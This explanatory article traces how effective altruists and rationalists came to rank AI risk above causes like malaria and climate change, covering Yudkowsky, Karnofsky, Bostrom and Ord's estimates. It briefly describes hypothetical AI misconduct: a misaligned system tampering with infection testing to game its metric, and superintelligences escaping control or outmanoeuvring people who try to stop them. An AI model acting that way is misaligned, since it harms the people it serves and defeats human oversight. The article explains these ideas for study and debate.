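# What effective altruists and rationalists believe about AI: the risk of catastrophe, the hope of curing disease and slowing climate change, and their influence on policy

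## Who effective altruists and rationalists are

Effective altruists and rationalists form two overlapping communities, strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area and around Oxford. Effective altruists try to find out how money and work can do the most good, while rationalists try to reason with fewer errors. Both communities took smarter-than-human artificial intelligence (AI) seriously long before most governments did. Many people in both expect AI to cure diseases but also fear that it could kill everyone.

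The hope that AI will cure diseases and the fear that it will cause a catastrophe both start from the premise that AI may become far more capable than people. A system that could discover in a month what would take biologists decades could also, if it pursued the wrong goal, outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to stop it. In an editorial that Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist wrote that leading effective altruists accept that AI may prove hugely benign but still want to slow its development.

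These views first circulated on blogs but now affect the AI industry and national politics. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit the AI company Anthropic, warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views, according to The Standard's explainer *Effective Altruism* (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of a slowdown, and the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name.

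### What effective altruists do

Much of effective altruism (EA) consists of giving money away. Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched in 2009, asks people to pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. The pledge was originally meant to fight global poverty, but pledgers now support other causes too.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to set up GiveWell, which helps donors choose a charity by publishing analyses of what charities achieve. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman explained in The Standard that earlier evaluators tended to look at overheads and executive pay. Those figures can mislead, since a charity with tiny overheads may still run a programme that helps nobody. GiveWell's analysts instead ask what a donation achieves, such as how many bed nets it pays for and how many children would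 have died of malaria without them.

Other effective altruists try to do good through their careers. The careers service 80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years), and its advisers help people find jobs where they can do the most good. A few effective altruists have chosen high-paying work so that they can donate the money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud, said he went into finance for this reason.

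Grant-making is the best-funded activity. The largest EA-linked funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it reportedly granted $30 million to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

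Impartiality ties these activities together. Effective altruists hold that a stranger's interests count as much as a neighbour's, and many extend the principle to animals and to people not yet born, which is why their range of causes can look odd. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports the movement, named three big causes to The Standard: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. AI belongs to the third and gets the most emphasis at present, but Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health and development had received much more money for many years (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

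### What rationalists do

Rationalists mostly read, write and argue. Their two main meeting places online are LessWrong, a discussion site, and Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that succeeded his Slate Star Codex. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009 and posted a long series of his own essays there on probability, science and cognitive bias (systematic errors in human judgement). Rationalists also hold meetups in many cities, and the Center for Applied Rationality in the Bay Area has taught their techniques in workshops. They use "rationality" to mean both forming true beliefs and acting in ways that achieve one's aims.

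The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) gives a fair idea of how rationalists train themselves to reason. One question involved a cancer test with a false-positive rate of 8%. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people have the cancer and that the test catches nine of them. It will also flag about 79 of the 990 healthy people. Only nine of the 88 people who test positive are ill, or about one in ten, but most people would first guess a far higher share. The correct estimate starts from how common the cancer is and then adjusts for the test result. Rationalists call this way of thinking Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes.

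The census organiser also asked people how much of one good they would trade for another, around a cycle of goods, to check whether their answers were consistent. Someone who values a sports car at ten holidays, a holiday at $3,000 and the same car at $60,000 is being inconsistent, because the first two answers imply that the car is worth $30,000. The organiser considers self-consistent values one of the "load bearing pieces of rationality". The communities demand the same consistency when they reason about lives, risks and money.

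### Where the communities meet and part

The two movements overlap heavily in membership and ideas, as The Standard noted, and both believe that preventing human extinction should be a top priority. They also share software, since the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of EA's internal debate takes place, runs on code from LessWrong.

EA is a moral appeal for a share of people's income or careers, while rationalism is a method of reasoning. Someone can spend years on LessWrong without giving anything to charity, and a GiveWell donor may pay for bed nets for decades without having an opinion about superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AI before LessWrong existed, so the subject was part of rationalism from the start. In EA, by contrast, its supporters had to make the case that it belonged beside malaria and farm animals as a cause. Nadav Brandes, a genetics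 researcher whom AFP interviewed at an EA conference in New York, found the new cause "a little bit off-putting" at first and later decided that he had been wrong.

### The terms they share

Members of both communities use a handful of terms in fairly fixed senses.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition is based on effects, so a system could qualify without excelling at everything. For example, AI that ran laboratories and factories well enough to produce a century's worth of economic growth in a decade would be transformative even if it were poor at other tasks, such as writing novels.

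Superintelligence refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including chess, virology, law, programming and negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. If a health ministry told a system to reduce the number of recorded infections, an aligned system would prevent infections. A misaligned one might interfere with the testing, which would also lower the recorded number but leave people ill.

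An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include an asteroid large enough to kill everyone and a permanent worldwide tyranny, even though people would survive the tyranny. A plague that killed half the world's population would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

Expected value is the tool for comparing actions whose results are uncertain. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

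EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A person who goes by expected value alone would choose a project with a 1% chance of saving 20,000 lives over a programme certain to save 100, because the project's expected value is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 lives. They would choose it knowing that it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Many people, including some effective altruists, are uncomfortable with that choice, but much of the case for working on unlikely catastrophes relies on the same kind of reasoning.

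### The main organisations

Seven bodies recur in the history of these ideas:

- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), in Oxford, runs the EA Global conferences and the Effective Altruism Forum and supports local groups.
- GiveWell researches charities, chiefly in global health, and recommends where to give.
- 80,000 Hours advises people on careers and now concentrates on AI.
- Coefficient Giving makes grants across global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other fields.
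- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute, studies the dangers of superintelligence and campaigns against building it.
- The Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied existential risk at Oxford University until it closed in 2024.
- The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, does research and advocacy on AI risk and organised a one-sentence public statement on extinction in 2023.

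### How many there are

Neither community keeps a membership list, so every figure is a proxy. The best recent numbers for effective altruism come from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Angelina Li's *CEA is growing again* (2026) sorts users of the centre's programmes by how deeply they are involved.

| Level of involvement | Example of what puts a person there | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
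| Exploring | Viewing three or more pages of the movement's website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively engaged | Completing an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to act on EA principles | Attending an EA Global conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Making a significant contribution | Holding a recognisably high-impact job | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

The rows cannot be added together, because anyone who qualifies for a higher level is also counted in the lower ones. The top row overcounts effective altruists, since its 40,208 people qualified by reading a few web pages. The bottom row leaves out people whose contribution is to donate, so it is probably too low. It is also partly extrapolated, because a data supplier's fault cut off the records in November 2025. The table omits people who practise EA without taking part in CEA's programmes.

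Researchers at Rethink Charity made a similar estimate of the community's size from the 2019 EA Survey. They estimated that it had about 6,500 members, with a 90% interval from 4,500 to 10,000, and that 2,000 to 3,000 of them were highly engaged. They compared the total with the weekly attendance of a mid-ranking American mega-church. The survey reaches only part of the community; *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan) reports roughly 1,850 respondents in 2024. Probably several thousand people, perhaps ten thousand, organise some serious part of their lives around EA, and several times as many take an interest.

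Rationalists are harder to count. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) thanks 5,975 people for taking part in Astral Codex Ten's survey, but not every reader of the blog is a rationalist, and many readers skip surveys. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, the LessWrong census organiser treats readers of LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten as a reasonable approximation of the community, while acknowledging that this is rough. LessWrong had about 4.2 million visitors in 2025, but that includes anyone who followed a link there once. The survey figure suggests a community of thousands, about the same order of magnitude as EA, and many of the same people must appear in both counts.

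### Who counts as a member

Neither community has a leader or a creed, so nobody can settle the question officially. CEA publishes a list of principles, including impartial altruism and open truth-seeking, and supports the EA movement but does not direct it. Yudkowsky has enormous influence among rationalists but no formal authority over them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that he thinks EA's lack of a leader is a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, called EA a movement of values rather than identity and said that people can interpret those values differently. Some effective altruists, for example, think they owe the world everything they can spare, while others give away a fixed share and live as they please on the rest.

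The labels are loose, so people have coined terms for partial affiliation. "EA-adjacent" and "rationalist-adjacent" describe people who share a group's social circle and reading but don't call themselves members. The organiser of the LessWrong census explicitly invited rationalist-adjacent people to respond. "Post-rationalists" say they have left the rationalist community.

Dario Amodei is the hardest person to classify, and his classification matters most. AFP describes him as a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from it. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was once his roommate and is married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky also works at Anthropic, and Bankman-Fried was an early investor in it. Yet Amodei says he is not part of the movement, and Scribner reports that neither he nor Daniela has ever identified as an effective altruist. He counts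 as one if judged by his friendships, funding and shared worries, but not if judged by what he calls himself.

Hindustan Times carried The Economist's claim that effective altruists helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim is easy to defend if the term includes people who moved in effective altruist circles. Counting only self-declared members would exclude Anthropic's chief executive and its president.

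## How a movement that hoped for superintelligence came to fear it

Some of the people who now warn most strongly about superintelligence once wanted to build it as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 for that purpose and came to see the danger over the next three years. Effective altruism began separately, among people who wanted to fight poverty and disease. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell first heard Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007, publicly rejected the case for funding them in 2012, and accepted by early 2015 that the risk was real.

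### Good, Vinge and the extropians

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave people far behind. He thought that human survival depended on building the first ultraintelligent machine early, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. According to the writer James Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

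In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this turning point the singularity and doubted that anyone could keep such an intelligence confined.

The extropians, a loose group of technology enthusiasts who gathered around a magazine and a mailing list from about 1990, mostly expected the singularity to be good. They hoped to live indefinitely, become more intelligent and settle space. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, posted on their list, as did Nick Bostrom, then a young Swedish philosopher, and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, published Yudkowsky's essays before LessWrong existed.

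Yudkowsky had been enthusiastic about technology since childhood. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls reading, at nine, a book in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle attacked predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up distrusting anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, and in 2008 he still thought history largely supported this view. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000. His fear of AI was an exception to this outlook.

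Eliezer Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once, he writes in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, that he would spend his life creating one. Four years later he set up the Singularity Institute to speed up the development of AI, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins.

### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky explained his reversal in a series of posts in 2008, where he treats his younger self as a separate and rather foolish person called "Eliezer1997". His central mistake was believing that a superintelligent machine would also be supremely moral. He had built his own ethical code by thinking hard, and a chimpanzee can't follow even a simple puzzle about cooperation, so he assumed that more intelligence would bring better morals. When people told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being good, he thought they were in denial.

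He then turned this into what he considered a formal argument. If some things really are right, a superintelligence would discover them better than people could, and would do them. If nothing is right or wrong, no outcome is worse than any other, so building the machine can't do any harm. Either way, one should build it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he traces the flaw to his unexamined assumption that whatever is right must also be an argument that would compel any mind. A machine might fully understand why people object to suffering and still have no tendency to prevent it.

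Yudkowsky's first doubts were about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In 1997 or 1998 he joined a debate in which other enthusiasts claimed that defence against hostile nanomachines would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and during the argument he noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He concluded, to his later embarrassment, that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology and that he should go even faster.

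By 2001 Yudkowsky was at least treating a machine's goals as a design problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether a humanlike or superhuman mind would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile" and described the features that a benevolent one would need. The full reversal came a little later. According to a LessWrong summary of *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recognised his mistakes when he began to think in terms of an optimisation process, which is anything that pushes the world towards a particular kind of outcome, whether or not it resembles a person. Natural selection, for example, produced eyes and wings but also parasites that eat their hosts alive. Seen this way, a powerful AI would push towards whatever target its design gave it, and nothing would correct the target if the designers got it wrong.

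Yudkowsky recounts in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw how dangerous they had been. A reader's comment records the lesson he drew, that a plan can have an excellent argument behind it and still kill you. Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the posts, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, dates the final change in his thinking to 2003.

He wrote this account of his own thinking from memory at least five years later, to teach readers a lesson about reasoning, and it probably makes the path look neater than it was. The 2001 document does confirm that he was worrying about hostile AI by then. He changed his mind because he found a fault in his own moral philosophy, not because of any experiment or accident. No AI system of 2002 could have harmed anyone in the way he feared. He still believed that intelligence is the most powerful force for changing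 the world, and that belief now made AI frightening. He also still wanted to build it. The institute's new aim was to work out how to make a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit what people want, before anybody built an unfriendly one.

### Bostrom's institute and a chapter with two sides

Bostrom reached a similar position through academic philosophy. His 2002 paper defined existential risk in much the sense used today and listed a badly programmed superintelligence as an example, alongside nuclear war and engineered disease. He imagined a superintelligence that was asked to solve a mathematical problem, turned the whole solar system into a calculating device, and killed the person who had asked. Bostrom also argued that people can't manage such risks by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first error to learn from it. Karnofsky later gave the lack of trial and error as a reason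 to distrust work on AI risk.

In November 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave these questions a place in a leading university. Toby Ord, who went on to co-found Giving What We Can, worked there, and the institute later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008). As the title suggests, his mature view was that a benevolent AI could help people through other dangers, but an AI with the wrong goals would be more dangerous than any of them.

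In the chapter, Yudkowsky describes an error he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This skips the question of whether the machine would have baking them as a goal. Yudkowsky found the same gap in the usual arguments on both sides. Optimists say that people should build a powerful AI because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives, while pessimists say that people shouldn't because it could wipe out humanity. Both arguments show only what the machine could do. On his account, what it would do depends on its goals, so the outcome depends on alignment. Its designers have to choose those goals and then succeed in building them in, and he regarded getting software to do what people mean as a major technical problem in itself.

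### From a drowning child to GiveWell

Effective altruism has different origins. The philosopher Peter Singer published *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* in 1972, after millions of refugees had fled East Bengal, many of them without enough food or shelter. He asked readers to imagine passing a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer's general principle was that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He argued that distance makes no moral difference, so someone who could save a refugee by going without a luxury is in much the same position as the person beside the pond.

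GiveWell and Giving What We Can gave people practical ways to act on this principle, and both at first focused on global poverty and health. GiveWell looked for charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and able to expand, criteria that an institute hoping to prevent a single future event could hardly meet.

The two groups nonetheless met almost immediately. Karnofsky describes the encounter in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), which he wrote while running the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2007, GiveWell's first year, he met several people who followed Yudkowsky's work, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. Karnofsky enjoyed their company and their habit of spelling out the reasons for every belief. He agreed that very powerful AI was possible and would not necessarily be friendly. But he saw few accomplishments among them, and when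 he tried their arguments on friends, the friends said the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

Writing publicly for GiveWell in June 2010, he said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to send money (GiveWell, 2010).

LessWrong brought the groups closer. An article urging readers to give generously and effectively appeared there in mid-2010, and later that year the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. Karnofsky believed the site had rarely discussed the topic before then. As more LessWrong readers took an interest in GiveWell, more of them asked him whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute instead.

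### Karnofsky's objections of 2012

Karnofsky answered on 11 May 2012 with *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He published it only on LessWrong because he assumed that everyone who cared would see it there. He raised three objections to the institute's theory, then criticised the organisation and a popular argument for funding it.

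**Karnofsky argued that even a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous.** He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence and believed it had an airtight proof that the machine was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the machine on, which made him more pessimistic on this point than the people he was criticising. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values, written the right ones down incorrectly, or given the machine a faulty picture of the world. He noted that cryptographers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. Complex plans also usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and the first test of this one would be switching the machine on.

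**The institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.** Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the result. In outline:

- Tool: calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, then explain the calculation to the user.
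- Agent: calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, then do it.

He argued that programmers can usually separate a program's calculations from its actions, so they could build a very intelligent tool that had no wishes and no reason to deceive anyone. Such a tool could even help them design a safe agent. Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway to beat their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of friendliness, and that security was the way to deal with reckless developers.

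**Karnofsky thought the feared scenario required too many things to go a particular way.** He argued that the institute's work would matter only if AI jumped suddenly from narrow skills to general superintelligence. He thought it more likely that specialised systems would improve bit by bit and change the world so much that theories from 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He believed the institute would probably achieve nothing, and that any effect it did have would raise the risk of extinction.

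Karnofsky was blunter about the organisation. He wrote that its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had few achievements to show for it, and that few impressive experts endorsed their arguments. They spent much of their time on activities unrelated to AI. The institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget.

Karnofsky also rejected the claim that the stakes were so high that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was minute. By that reasoning, a donation with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion billion lives has an expected value of a million lives, far more than the same money could save by buying bed nets. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, after Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill an astronomical number of people. Someone who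 simply multiplies the number of lives by the probability that the threat is real will hand over the money. The institute's leaders rejected the argument too, although many of their supporters relied on it.

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted many of the complaints about its competence and conceded that it had never written a clear answer to the tool argument. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he took the job and called the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

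In those comments, a systems administrator gave the best reply to the tool argument. He said that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question, found that they did it reliably, and then gave them the power to act so that he wouldn't have to keep dealing with them. He was turning tools into agents because agents were more convenient. AI companies have since followed roughly this path, from chatbots that answer questions to agents that write and run code with little supervision.

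### What persuaded him

Four years later, Karnofsky announced that he had been wrong about AI risk. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarizes his change of mind, and the longer account explains it in unusual detail. It is the clearest recorded case of a leading effective altruist being persuaded on this question.

He changed his mind mostly because of evidence about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they ignored the Singularity Institute, they must have good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

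Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He concluded that the experts had no hidden rebuttal, and that no academic field had real expertise in the subject.

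He also had technical reasons. Researchers were making progress with deep learning, in which a program learns from large amounts of data, and with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Open Philanthropy concedes in its account that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that both methods make it very hard to see how a system reaches its conclusions. He had recognised these possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

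Karnofsky had also come to think better of the people making the case. The institute, by now renamed MIRI, was better run. Its key staff and those at Bostrom's institute generally argued that the scenarios they feared had at least a 1% or 10% chance of happening, rather than resting their case on minute probabilities. Karnofsky had also read more history and decided that some thinkers, such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, had been right about a great deal through simple reasoning that their contemporaries found repugnant, which made him more willing to take strange arguments seriously.

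Karnofsky's account is candid, but he doesn't answer everything he had said in 2012. He discusses the tool argument and the silence of experts at length, but doesn't specifically address his claim that AI would change the world gradually and make early theories useless. He had no need to retract his claim that even a carefully designed superintelligence would probably be disastrous, since it supports the case for worrying. The silence of experts is also weak evidence in either direction. It had misled him in 2012, and finding that they had no strong rebuttal did not show that the danger was real. He acknowledged that his social circle had played a part, though he thought it was a minor one. One of his housemates was Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The influence of his social circle is hard to separate from Karnofsky's other reasons, because he learned much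 of what he knew about AI researchers from friends.

### The 2015 open letter

A conference in Puerto Rico over the first weekend of 2015 settled the matter for Karnofsky. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with existential risk, brought AI researchers together with people who feared superintelligence, and circulated an open letter among them. It published the letter on 12 January. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and the founders of the AI company DeepMind signed it.

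The letter called for research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. It presented the benefits before the dangers, and said that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable". GiveWell's founders had gone into charity because of these same problems, which the letter now described as ones that AI might solve if it were developed well. A longer accompanying document discussed superintelligence and the possible loss of human control, along with nearer-term concerns such as self-driving cars and lost jobs.

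Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped to run the institute, wanted the letter to be broad enough to unite people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk with researchers such as Oren Etzioni, who thought that alarmist coverage was damaging their field. The signatures therefore show that many experts considered safety research worthwhile, but they are much weaker evidence of how many expected a catastrophe. Karnofsky likewise did not take the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but together with reports from the conference, it convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had once imagined did not exist.

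Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy decided to contribute after investigating the programme. Karnofsky worried for a while that the sudden attention had made the field too popular to need his help. During 2015 he changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive, and in 2016 he called the subject an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. He still defended donors who preferred GiveWell's top charities, and disagreed that caring about future generations made it irrational to give to those charities.

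## Why they rank AI above malaria and climate change

Effective altruists who put AI first usually think malaria and climate change are important too, but believe the next dollar does more good if it is spent on AI. Many reach this conclusion by counting all the people who might live over the next million or billion years. Someone who counts only people alive now can reach it too, but the conclusion then depends much more on how large the danger is and how far money can reduce it.

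### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving devised the method that effective altruists commonly use to compare causes. 80,000 Hours gives a more exact version, with three factors, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness depends on how much people already spend on the problem.

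*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes the three factors as ratios:

Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels out "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources". This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

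Neglectedness matters because the first donors to a cause usually take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours puts yearly spending at roughly $100 million for the effort against factory farming and $300 billion for global health. An extra $1 million would enlarge the first field by 1% and the second by only about 0.0003%. Vaccinating children does a great deal of good, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pay for much of it. Neglect isn't enough by itself, though, because a neglected problem may also be hard to solve. Few institutes study the underlying causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

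Malaria scores well on tractability because bed nets are cheap and known to work. By the figures 80,000 Hours uses, malaria accounts for 2.7% of the world's ill health and cancer for 8%. A cause with weaker evidence can rank as high only if it is much larger or much more neglected, and supporters of work on AI think AI is both.

### Bostrom on delay and extinction

80,000 Hours measures scale from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bostrom (2003) gave an influential argument for this view in *Astronomical Waste*, starting from what is lost when technology develops too slowly.

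Bostrom supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have outlined but not built, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster would then have room for this many simulated people:

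10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

Bostrom calculates that if each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that software could be a person, he offers a lower estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. Even then, a one-second delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

These figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay postpones settlement whereas extinction rules it out for good. Suppose that the settled future would last a billion years. A year's delay loses a billionth of its value, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth. The delay that would exactly cancel this gain is:

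0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

People can realistically delay technology by only years or decades, so someone who wants to maximise the expected number of good lives should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. Writers now typically use Bostrom's title to mean the loss of the future rather than its delay, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*.

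The argument depends on some strong premises. People must be able to settle space, or at least survive for a very long time. The future lives must be worth living, and the trillionth happy life must count about as much as the first. A life in the distant future must also count nearly as much as one today, although Bostrom thinks his conclusion could hold even with a modest discount for time.

The most disputed premise is that creating happy people is good. This belongs to an impersonal view, which also counts people who might never exist. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to particular people, in this case those already alive. On that view, extinction is terrible because it kills people, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

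Bostrom argued that on a person-affecting view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, a loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would live long enough to enjoy a future in which humans had settled space, perhaps for billions of years. Those people would have an enormous stake in avoiding extinction, but they would also need the technology to arrive before they died of old age, which gives them a reason to hurry that doesn't apply on the impersonal view.

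### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each major danger over the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
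| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Ord explained his AI figure in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a 20% chance that they would lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. The 20% is a judgement, which Ord based on the argument that people control the planet's future because of their unusual mental abilities, and would be making something that exceeded those abilities.

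He had firmer evidence about natural dangers than about AI, because humans have survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries and have no such record with AI. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower.

Ord told readers to treat his estimates as orders of magnitude and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, a researcher who worked with the group Convergence Analysis, thought even this was too confident. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* he also noted that Ord never defines "unaligned AI" exactly, so it is unclear whether the term covers, for example, a dictator who uses an obedient AI to take over the world.

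In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers but judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and that the picture for AI was mixed. The encouraging signs were that language models learn a lot about human values from their training text and need not act as agents, and that governments had started to take the danger seriously. But the largest technology companies were now racing each other. In a later podcast with The Generalist, Ord still put the total risk at about one in six. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that AI systems improving themselves would probably not start an intelligence explosion, and that human-level general AI could easily be more than a decade away.

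### Why climate change comes lower

Ord's estimate for climate change is a hundredth of his estimate for AI, because severe warming could cause immense suffering and still leave humanity able to recover. He looked into whether the oceans might boil away in a runaway greenhouse effect, as probably happened on Venus, and found a paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause one. He was less reassured about a "moist greenhouse", which could add some 40°C. It also seems unlikely, but some models allow for it.

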